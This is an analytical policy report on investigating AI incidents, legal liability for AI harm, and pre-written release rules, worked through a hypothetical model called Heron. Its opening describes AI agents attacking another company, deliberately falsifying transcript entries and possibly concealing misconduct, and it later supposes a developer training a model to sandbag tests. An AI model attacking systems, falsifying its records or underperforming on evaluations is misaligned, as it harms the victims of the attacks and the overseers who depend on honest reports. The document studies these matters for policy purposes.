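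Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7 per cent of them agents had deliberately falsified some entries. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They found no case in which an agent had successfully altered its records afterwards, but could not rule it out. To estimate how much was missing, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

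With records like these, investigators can be more confident about what they found than about what they didn't find. Their conclusion that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack doesn't depend on every transcript being complete, and an agent hiding misconduct would have no obvious reason to invent more of it. But a single much worse act could be in the missing tenth of the records, or an agent could have concealed it, so the fact that the report describes no such act is only moderate evidence that there was none.

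The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators caught it making errors and accepting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also report being aware that a harsh account might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

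The agreed scope determined which failures METR's investigators could find. Their seven questions were mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training. The investigators could therefore report a lot about the models' conduct but little about which of the operators' failures were necessary for the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's own report, published the same day, which shows that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. METR had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims. Someone who read only METR's account could easily blame the models, because nobody had asked METR to examine the company.

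### METR's proposals for root-cause investigations

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. A full investigation would examine how the agent behaved, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, which parts of its training produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would work. The table compares the access METR proposes with what it got at OpenAI and what Anthropic has agreed to or planned.

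| | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with an option to extend |
| Running the models involved | All of them | Not the main one | Planned in July |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, with gaps | Includes some from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews | In-depth talks with nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
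| Causes in training | Search the training data and, ideally, retrain without parts of it | Out of scope | Not specified |

Being able to run the model matters most for judging its conduct. The reruns did more than anything else to overturn Anthropic's July account, and nobody can do them from a transcript alone. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model in its incident and said that even its own researchers could not use it. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it leaves outsiders to rely on what the model wrote. A company could get most of the benefits of both containment and reruns by letting investigators run the model in an isolated environment.

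METR accepts that a full investigation might last for months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. But publishing quickly can limit the analysis, as Anthropic says it did in its July account. Still, the affected organisations needed to know at once, and two of the three had not noticed the intrusions. Investigators can report the known facts early and leave the question of fault open.

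By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share that assessment's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. If Anthropic has and uses similar rights over the incident report, readers may learn what METR concluded about Mythos 5 without being able to check much of the reasoning.

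## Proving that an AI system caused harm

An investigator can publish the facts of an incident without deciding who was at fault, but a court hearing a compensation claim has to decide who pays. In an ordinary civil case, the injured person must prove that the product was defective or the defendant was at fault, that they suffered damage, and that the defect or fault caused it. In English-speaking countries, the court usually has to find each of these more likely than not. If the evidence for any one of them is too weak, the injured person bears the whole loss.

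To prove *negligence*, the claimant has to show that the defendant was careless, and following common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a US decision from 1932 that found a tugboat's owner in breach of the duty of care because the boat lacked a working radio. Most tugboats had none, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry weight in US courts. Under *strict liability*, which applies to defective products, the claimant does not have to show carelessness but still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

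A claim for harm is harder to prove when it involves an AI system. A person who falls from a ladder can bring the broken rung to court, but someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice may have only a memory of it. The developer has the conversation log, the test results and the model, though it may have replaced the model since. Asking the model again proves little, because it may answer differently. Even with all the records, experts may be unable to explain why it gave that answer. These difficulties favor the developer, because the injured person ordinarily has the burden of proof.

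### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), changes who loses in some of these cases. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. (Some summaries give a date one day later, which the EU corrected in May.) It counts software as a product and covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so the organisations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into could not use it to recover their own losses.

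Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company can ask for the claimant's evidence in a similar way.

The court presumes that the product was defective if:

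- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required;
- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The court presumes the causal link once the defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect. Some cases remain excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex. In those cases, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that each element it presumes is "likely". The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

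The directive's articles do not define "likely", and the presumption's effect will differ between countries. In Ireland, claimants already win if their case is more likely than not to be true, so the presumption would add little if "likely" means above 50 per cent. German courts ordinarily require the judge to be convinced, so a claimant whose case is 65 per cent likely to be true could lose under the ordinary rule but win under the presumption.

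EU judges had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty. In 2017 the same court allowed national judges to infer a defect and a causal link in vaccine cases without a scientific consensus. The pacemaker reasoning suits AI well because every copy of a model is the same, so evidence about how often the model fails applies to the copy the claimant used.

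A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A developer therefore cannot use this defense merely because its own weak tests missed a discoverable defect. Courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, but a developer that never kept logs may have nothing to withhold. Courts could close much of this gap by treating missing records as one of the difficulties of proof that justify presuming a defect.

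### One case under both rules

Suppose Mira takes a blood thinner and asks a paid health app whether she can add a common painkiller. As she remembers it, the app says yes. Ten days later she has a stomach bleed. She no longer has the conversation, and the company has replaced the model. People on blood thinners sometimes bleed anyway, so her doctors will say only that there is a 30 to 70 per cent chance the painkiller caused the bleed.

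If the ordinary rule applies in a country where Mira cannot obtain the log, she can prove the damage with her hospital records. Her only evidence of a defect is her memory, and in the company's tests the app gave the right warning 98 per cent of the time. Even if the judge believes her, the doctors' range does not make a causal link more likely than not, so the company wins although nobody has shown that its advice was harmless.

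Under the directive, Mira's medical records and proof that she used the app that day would probably make her claim plausible. The court orders the company to hand over the log and its tests on drug interactions. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes that the defect caused the bleed, because a failure to warn about this painkiller typically leads to this kind of harm. Mira wins because the doctors are uncertain about the cause, so the company cannot show that it was something else.

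Better evidence could reverse this. Suppose the log shows that the app did give the bad advice, but a large study finds serious bleeds in 4 of every 1,000 similar people on the blood thinner alone and in 7 of every 1,000 who add the painkiller. If the extra three bleeds are due to the painkiller, the chance that it caused Mira's is

3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43.

A claimant who relies only on such figures must show that the risk more than doubled. Under the directive, the company would try to rebut the presumption with the same study. The directive does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be, but the company wins if it has to show only that another cause is more likely than not.

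| Evidence | Ordinary rule | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Company withholds the log; doctors say 30 to 70% | Company wins | Mira wins |
| Log shows that the app gave a proper warning | Company wins | Company wins |
| Log shows bad advice; study puts the chance at 43% | Company wins | Depends on the rebuttal required |
| Log shows bad advice; study puts the chance at 60% | Mira wins | Mira wins |

The presumption makes the clearest difference when the company withholds evidence and nobody has reliable figures. It also gives the company a reason to disclose the log and pay for the study.

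### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered cases that product law does not, such as discrimination. Suppose an employer carelessly sets up an AI system that ranks job applicants, and the system puts a qualified woman near the bottom. She would have had to prove that the employer was careless and that the low ranking cost her the job. The court could then have presumed that the carelessness led to the low ranking, if that was reasonably likely.

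The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had argued that companies already faced the AI Act and the revised product rules, and that more rules would add costs before anyone knew whether they were needed. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. Supporters feared that without the proposal, claimants would face different rules in each of the 27 member states and large technology companies would benefit. Some consumer advocates had thought the proposal too weak because claimants would still have had to prove fault.

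Waiting is reasonable for physical injuries, since the revised product rules cover most of them and court cases will soon show how well those rules work. Waiting is harder to defend for discrimination and business losses, because product claims will reveal little about these harms and the people affected must rely on national law in the meantime.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits over chatbots in the United States are testing the ordinary rule. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

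Adam's family alleges that ChatGPT isolated him from them and encouraged his suicidal thinking. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did and kept the conversations going while self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. OpenAI replied in a court filing that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

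California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. It need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier risk factors do not settle the question, and a chatbot may most affect people who are already at risk. The referrals show that a safeguard worked some of the time, but not what effect the other messages had. The family's figures are good evidence of how ChatGPT behaved and what OpenAI could have noticed, but weaker evidence that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently.

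Adam's death does not by itself show that ChatGPT contributed to it. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal thinking or planning. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no influence on them. The case therefore depends on what Adam's conversations contained and what else was happening in his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, similarly predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims against chatbot makers will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

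The court has so far dealt mainly with procedure and does not appear to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths at issue. In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). At a July hearing, lawyers for the families said they expected 50 or more suits, and Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

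A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a service, strict product liability would not apply, and the families would have to prove carelessness as well as causation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a similar suit against Character.AI proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling, which treats the app as a product for claims about its defects but not for claims about the ideas it expresses. The decision does not bind California's courts, and it was not a finding about causation, because the judge ruled before any trial, when a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true.

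Some claims against OpenAI may not require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. That dispute is largely about whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, which the states can examine using the company's own documents.

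### Reporting an incident before anyone knows the cause

Regulators need to hear about possible dangers long before a court could decide what caused them. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job, must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough, and the limit is ten days. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later study of the causes.

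A low standard makes sense here because a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and an investigation, while a missed danger leaves other users exposed. Companies may still hesitate to report if they expect claimants to treat the report as an admission of fault. Under US medical device rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, and AI regulators could adopt the same rule.

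The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and sorts events into *incidents*, in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and *hazards*, which could plausibly have led to harm but did not. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* classifies the Anthropic intrusions as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential".

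An AI system wrote that entry's explanation, which attributes the intrusions to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. In later experiments, Anthropic also found fault with the models' conduct. The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's entries as the OECD's official views. The label is reasonable for sorting news stories, but it is weak evidence about which failure caused the harm.

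### What each standard does to a count

Suppose 100 people suffer harm after using AI systems, and investigators estimate the chance that the system caused the harm at 90 per cent in 10 cases, 60 per cent in 20, 30 per cent in 30 and 5 per cent in 40. We should then expect AI to have caused the harm in about 9 + 12 + 9 + 2 = 32 cases. The AI Act gives no figure for "reasonable likelihood", so the table uses 25 per cent as an illustration.

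| Standard for counting a case | Cases counted | Of these, expected number AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% likely | 10 | 9 |
| More likely than not | 30 | 21 |
| Reasonable likelihood (25% or more) | 60 | 30 |
| Any suspicion | 100 | 32 |

The count ranges from 10 to 100 depending on the standard of proof, although the harm is the same. The civil standard gives a total close to 32, but partly because its errors happen to nearly cancel out. It includes about nine cases that AI did not cause and leaves out about 11 that it did. A regulator that replaced it with "reasonable likelihood" would double the count without any system becoming more dangerous. If the database also listed 50 hazards, adding them to the 100 suspected cases would give a total of 150, a third of which involved no harm.

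Changes in incident counts over time can mislead too. If the number of reported incidents rises by half while the use of AI doubles, the rate per use has fallen by a quarter. A database built from news stories also grows when journalists become more interested in AI, and it misses any harm that nobody publicises. Researchers could estimate how many reported incidents AI caused by investigating a random sample in depth. If AI had caused half the incidents in a large sample, that would suggest it had caused about 30 of the 60 cases in the table, but it would give no estimate of unreported harms.

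## How a default can be written down in advance

In many of the decisions so far, outsiders could identify the default only afterwards, from what the decision-maker did when the evidence didn't settle the question. A decision-maker can instead write the default down before the evidence arrives, when nobody knows whom it will favour. A complete written default has seven parts: the claim at issue, who must establish it, the standard of proof, the evidence that counts, who judges it, what happens if the question stays open, and the date or event that reopens the decision.

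### A rule for one model

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it through its own servers. Before testing how well Heron can hack, the company publishes this rule.

| Part | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, Heron breaks into fewer than 5 per cent of well-defended company networks |
| Who must establish it | The company |
| Standard of proof | 95 per cent confidence |
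| Evidence that counts | 60 runs on simulated networks from an outside evaluator, with a refusal counting as a failure |
| Who judges | Three people from outside the company |
| Action if the question stays open | Monitored access for 200 organisations that the company has checked |
| What reopens it | New training, a further set of runs or a real break-in; after six months, access ends unless the judges renew it |

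If the company establishes the claim, it sells access to everyone. If the runs show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is 5 per cent or more, the company keeps Heron off the market.

Heron breaks in twice, fails 52 times and refuses six times. Two successes in 60 is a rate of 3.3 per cent, but chance matters a good deal in so small a sample. The 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is about 10 per cent, and the lower limit is about 0.6 per cent. Since 5 per cent lies between them, the test doesn't settle whether the true rate is above or below 5 per cent, and only the 200 organisations get access.

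The next table changes one part at a time and keeps the same 60 runs.

| Part changed | New entry | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 12 per cent | Everyone |
| Who must establish it | A critic must show a rate of 5 per cent or more | Everyone |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Everyone |
| Evidence that counts | A refusal counts as a success | Nobody |
| Who judges | The chief executive, who blames both break-ins on a set-up error and counts them as failures | Everyone |
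| Action if the question stays open | Sale to all customers | Everyone |
| What reopens it | Nothing | The 200 organisations, indefinitely |

Six of the seven changes alter the decision immediately. Counting refusals as successes gives eight successes in 60 and a lower limit of about 6.8 per cent, so the same runs now show danger. The chief executive's ruling leaves no successes in 60 and an upper limit of 4.9 per cent, just low enough to establish the claim. It mattered who the judge was because the published rule did not cover set-up errors.

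If the company is allowed to sell Heron to everyone while the question is open, it bears the burden of proof in name only, because it loses nothing by failing to meet that burden. Someone reading a safety policy should therefore look early for what happens when the company cannot make its case.

Existing rules and proposals usually specify only some of the seven parts. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave no figure for the standard of proof. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress designate high-risk areas of government and prohibit certain types of AI there by default. The president would need Congress's approval to use them. This specifies who must persuade whom and what happens if the president fails, but it leaves members of Congress free to choose their own standard of proof.

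According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires developers to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This should make it easier to see whether the manager who owns a risk also judges the evidence about it, but it does not make that judgement independent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to go further by ending its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

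### Limited release and approvals that expire

A limited release, like Heron's, is one of many options between yes and no, and developers already use it. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard so that the required safeguards depended on who would use the model. A model open to the public still had to pass intensive *red-teaming*, in which experts try to defeat its protections. The company instead required access controls and monitoring for internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers.

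A limited release works mainly by reducing the number of people who might misuse the model. Suppose a million people would use Heron after a general release and one in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, would try to attack someone with it. If the 200 organisations have 10,000 staff between them, and checking cuts the share of attackers to one in 100,000, the chance of even one attacker is about 10 per cent. The company can also withdraw access if something goes wrong.

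The same filtering makes six months without an incident uninformative about misuse, because hardly any of the 10,000 staff would have attacked anyone even if Heron were an excellent tool for it. The company may learn from their work what Heron can do, but it should also use the time to run more tests. If Heron kept succeeding at the same rate, about 500 runs in total would establish the claim.

An expiry date keeps a provisional decision from becoming permanent through neglect, because whoever wants to continue must make the case again. Aviation's rules on software tools likewise require a new case when a tool's operating environment changes. Zietsman describes a more flexible version from the US Food and Drug Administration. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can file a plan listing expected software changes and the performance results that would require a new application. The company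 behind Heron could similarly agree in advance to revisit the decision after a small update only if Heron's score on a short set of test networks rises.

Zietsman proposes that the documents governing an AI system specify a maximum period of validity, the events that end it, and a person responsible for starting the review. Xavier proposes that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months. The closest current practice at a frontier developer is probably Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. However, Anthropic's policy does not withdraw permission to use a model if a report is late.

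An expiry date favours whoever benefits when nobody acts. The limited release of Heron ends after six months if nobody acts, which protects the public from neglect. An expiring ban, such as an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, has the opposite effect because the banned activity can resume if nobody acts.

### Burdens that shift

A rule can also leave the burden of proof on critics at first and move it to the developer once there is some evidence of danger. California has done this with chemicals since voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. As Cranor explains in *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65*, the state first lists a chemical as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. It can rely on findings by certain other bodies, including findings based only on animal tests, so it seldom has to assess a chemical from scratch. After that, a business that exposes people to the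 chemical must warn them or show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For cancer, it must show that a lifetime's exposure more likely than not adds no more than one case per 100,000 people. The business can also reduce the exposure or stop using the chemical.

By 2006 the state had listed about 500 substances for cancer and 277 for reproductive harm. Manufacturers took mercury out of nasal sprays and reduced the lead in calcium supplements. Cranor, who served on one of the state's scientific committees, considers the law reasonably effective but acknowledges that someone would need to compare the fall in exposure with what other states achieved.

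For AI, the initial evidence could come from a quick screening test. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are too dangerous, and the screen flags 48 of these along with 285 of the 950 safe ones. The developers of the 333 flagged models would have to show that theirs were safe enough. The developers of the other 667 would not have to prove anything, though two of those models would be dangerous. This would save much effort, but only while the screen can distinguish between models. A screen that flagged models for passing the quick biology tests would put the burden on almost every developer from the start, because nearly all new models now pass them.

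### Penalty defaults

Proposition 65 also gives businesses a reason to share what they know. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described this kind of rule in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). When a contract does not cover some event, courts often choose the term that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a *penalty default* instead, a term that the better-informed party would not want, so that this party shares what it knows to avoid it.

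One example is an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering the mill's broken crankshaft to the makers of a replacement, and the court held that the carrier did not have to pay for lost profits it could not have foreseen. A miller with an unusual amount to lose therefore has a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

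In *Framing Rules*, Karkkainen applies the idea to regulation. Ordinarily, a US agency has to justify each restriction, so companies gain by keeping quiet about their products' dangers. Under Proposition 65, a company that fails to warn people properly faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and it can never be sure that a court will find its warnings adequate. It is safe only if its emissions are below a level the state has set. Companies therefore wanted the state to set those levels and volunteered a lot of data to help. Karkkainen reports that the state set nearly 300 of them within a few months of the law's passage. That seems too fast, since Cranor dates the committee's work on the strength of different carcinogens to 1991 and 1992, but the companies' change of attitude matters more than the timing.

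The default for Heron works as a penalty default too. If the limited release costs the company $5 million a month in lost sales, it has good reason to spend, say, $900,000 on 440 more runs. If the company's private tests went badly, it might prefer to accept the limited release and say nothing. But if everyone knows the company can afford the extra runs, its silence is some evidence that Heron is dangerous.

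A penalty default works only if a developer with a safe model can escape the penalty. If no available test could show that any model is safe, the default restricts every developer and produces no information. A penalty default also needs enforcement. The EU's chemicals law has a rule of "no data, no market", but ClientEarth, an environmental campaign group, reports that 93 per cent of the company files that the EU's chemicals agency checked lacked vital safety data. The share among all files may be lower if the agency chose suspicious ones to check, but many companies evidently kept selling without producing the data.

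Penalty defaults are well established in contract and environmental law. The EU's new product liability rules also contain one, under which courts will presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. Nobody appears to have used one to decide whether a frontier model may be released. California's experience with Proposition 65 suggests that passing one would be hard, since businesses there widely dislike the law and their opposition defeated similar proposals in other states.

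### Registering the analysis before the test

*Preregistration* means filing a dated plan for a study before collecting the data. The plan fixes the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result, so nobody can choose them later to suit the findings. Medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large US heart trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 published later, after registration became the rule. Other things also changed over those years, but such a large drop suggests that some earlier successes depended on choices researchers made after seeing the data.

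A plan also has to cover attempts that the final report would leave out. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers how many versions of their instructions they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Suppose Heron's true success rate is exactly 5 per cent, so that the company's claim is false. The chance of no successes in 60 runs, which would establish the claim, is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. If the company quietly tries 15 versions of the instructions with 60 runs each, and the wording makes no difference, the chance that at least one version produces no successes is

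1 − 0.954¹⁵ ≈ 0.51.

The company could then publish that version alone, and every number in its report would be correct.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to state which results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also report whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits dangerous subjects because a public plan might reveal too much about the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether a test's designers registered their plans before building it. This matters because the choice of easy or hard tasks can determine the result before any model is tested.

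The wet-lab trial of novices shows that researchers can register a study of dangerous capabilities, but *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI publication venues did not require registration. Scientists in other fields say it adds stress and lengthens projects, though they generally recommend it. For release decisions, a developer should also register what it will do after each possible result, including an inconclusive one. Otherwise it can follow its analysis plan and still improvise the decision.

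A registered plan still leaves everyone free to act on unexpected findings. If Heron attacked a computer outside the test, the company should respond even though its plan covered only break-ins on simulated networks. It would report the finding as unplanned.

### A public list of judgement calls

Even a careful report can present a choice about values as if it were a technical detail. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes that the European Commission's AI Office publish a classified list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such choices. Developers would record what they decided at each point and on what principles, but the list would not tell them what to decide. The Office could then compare companies and challenge the choices of those that often differed from the rest.

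Martino Lena gives three examples:

- OpenAI counted a refusal as a success when it tested what Astra could do, which makes a missed danger less likely and a false alarm more likely.
- It released Astra although monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder, and relied mainly on the model's alignment.
- Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, only days before its chief executive called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

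The first example supports the proposal most strongly. For Heron, the same choice about refusals turns an open question into a finding of danger, and two companies that chose differently could not compare their results. OpenAI disclosed its choice, as Martino Lena acknowledges, but a reader has to find it in a long document and recognise why it matters. A common list would make it much easier to find. The third example fits less well. A decision about who gets access may have had commercial or political reasons, and a company could record it under a respectable principle without revealing those reasons.

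The main difficulty with the proposal is deciding what to list. Testers make hundreds of small choices, and many of them shift the balance between missed dangers and false alarms, as the pathologists' readings of rat-liver slides did. Listing them all would make the important ones hard to find. The Office could instead ask developers to report only the choices that would change the conclusion if reversed. For Heron, that would include the rule on refusals and the treatment of set-up errors, but probably not the order of the runs.

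A list of choices would also not change who bears the burden of proof. It would show the Office how a company reached its conclusion, but not what should happen if the Office disagrees or the evidence is inconclusive. Martino Lena suggests including the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code of Practice. No regulator has tried it yet, though the Office could build a first version from documents that companies have already published.

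### Objections to fixed rules

The best evidence that written rules become outdated comes from Anthropic. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a rule that testers spend 1 per cent of computing power on elicitation and a rule setting a sixfold safety margin, because new research could make such details obsolete.

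The standard can stay fixed while the tests change. If someone invents a more realistic simulated network, only the evidence entry in Heron's rule has to change. The judges could first check that the new test detects hacking ability in older models at least as well as the old one did, then approve it before anyone runs Heron on it. The 5 per cent limit, the 95 per cent confidence and the limited release would stay in place.

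Anthropic did something like this in 2024. It kept the burden of proof on itself and kept its rule for cases of doubt, but it had no numerical standard of proof to hold constant. Because both the tests and the standard were flexible, its leaders could later clear Claude Opus 4.6 largely on the basis of a staff survey.

The reply does not fully answer the objection, because claims can become outdated too. The first version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had set, did not call for those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation. In July 2026 it was still revising its threshold for automated AI research, which it said "has proven difficult to operationalize". A fixed rule therefore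 needs a procedure for changing both the claim and the tests.

Fixed rules also invite gaming, which can do good or harm, as Karkkainen's account of US environmental law shows. Federal agencies must write a long impact statement for any project with "significant" environmental effects. Each statement takes at least 18 months and typically costs millions of dollars. Agencies avoid writing one about 50,000 times a year by filing a shorter assessment instead, often after redesigning the project to do less damage. Staying below the threshold protects the environment in this case because the threshold is roughly tied to the damage a project does.

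Another US law makes factories report their toxic emissions by weight, regardless of how toxic each chemical is. A factory that replaced 1,000 pounds of one chemical with 10 pounds of another that was 1,000 times as toxic would report a 99 per cent reduction, even though the total toxicity of its emissions had risen tenfold. A developer could similarly train Heron to fail on the practice networks without making it any less dangerous elsewhere. The evaluator can make this harder by keeping the networks secret and changing them between tests.

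The numbers in Heron's rule, such as 5 and 95 per cent, are judgements, and some critics may object that they suggest a precision nobody has. The company should explain how it chose them, and it can also publish the range over which they matter. Heron's results establish the claim for any limit above about 10 per cent and refute it for any limit below about 0.6 per cent, and the default decides between those figures. A critic who prefers a limit of 3 per cent can see that the result would still be open, which nobody could work out from a promise to prevent "significant" risk.

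The most serious objection is that a company can rewrite its own rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026. It keeps a public record of the changes, but it may publish a new version on the day that version takes effect.

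A company could limit the temptation to change a rule to clear a particular model by promising that any model it has begun to test will stay under the rule in force when testing began. It could still correct a bad rule for future models. If a test turned out to be badly flawed, outside judges could allow an exception and publish their reasons. The company could break its promise, which is why the Future of Life Institute wants thresholds that outsiders can enforce.
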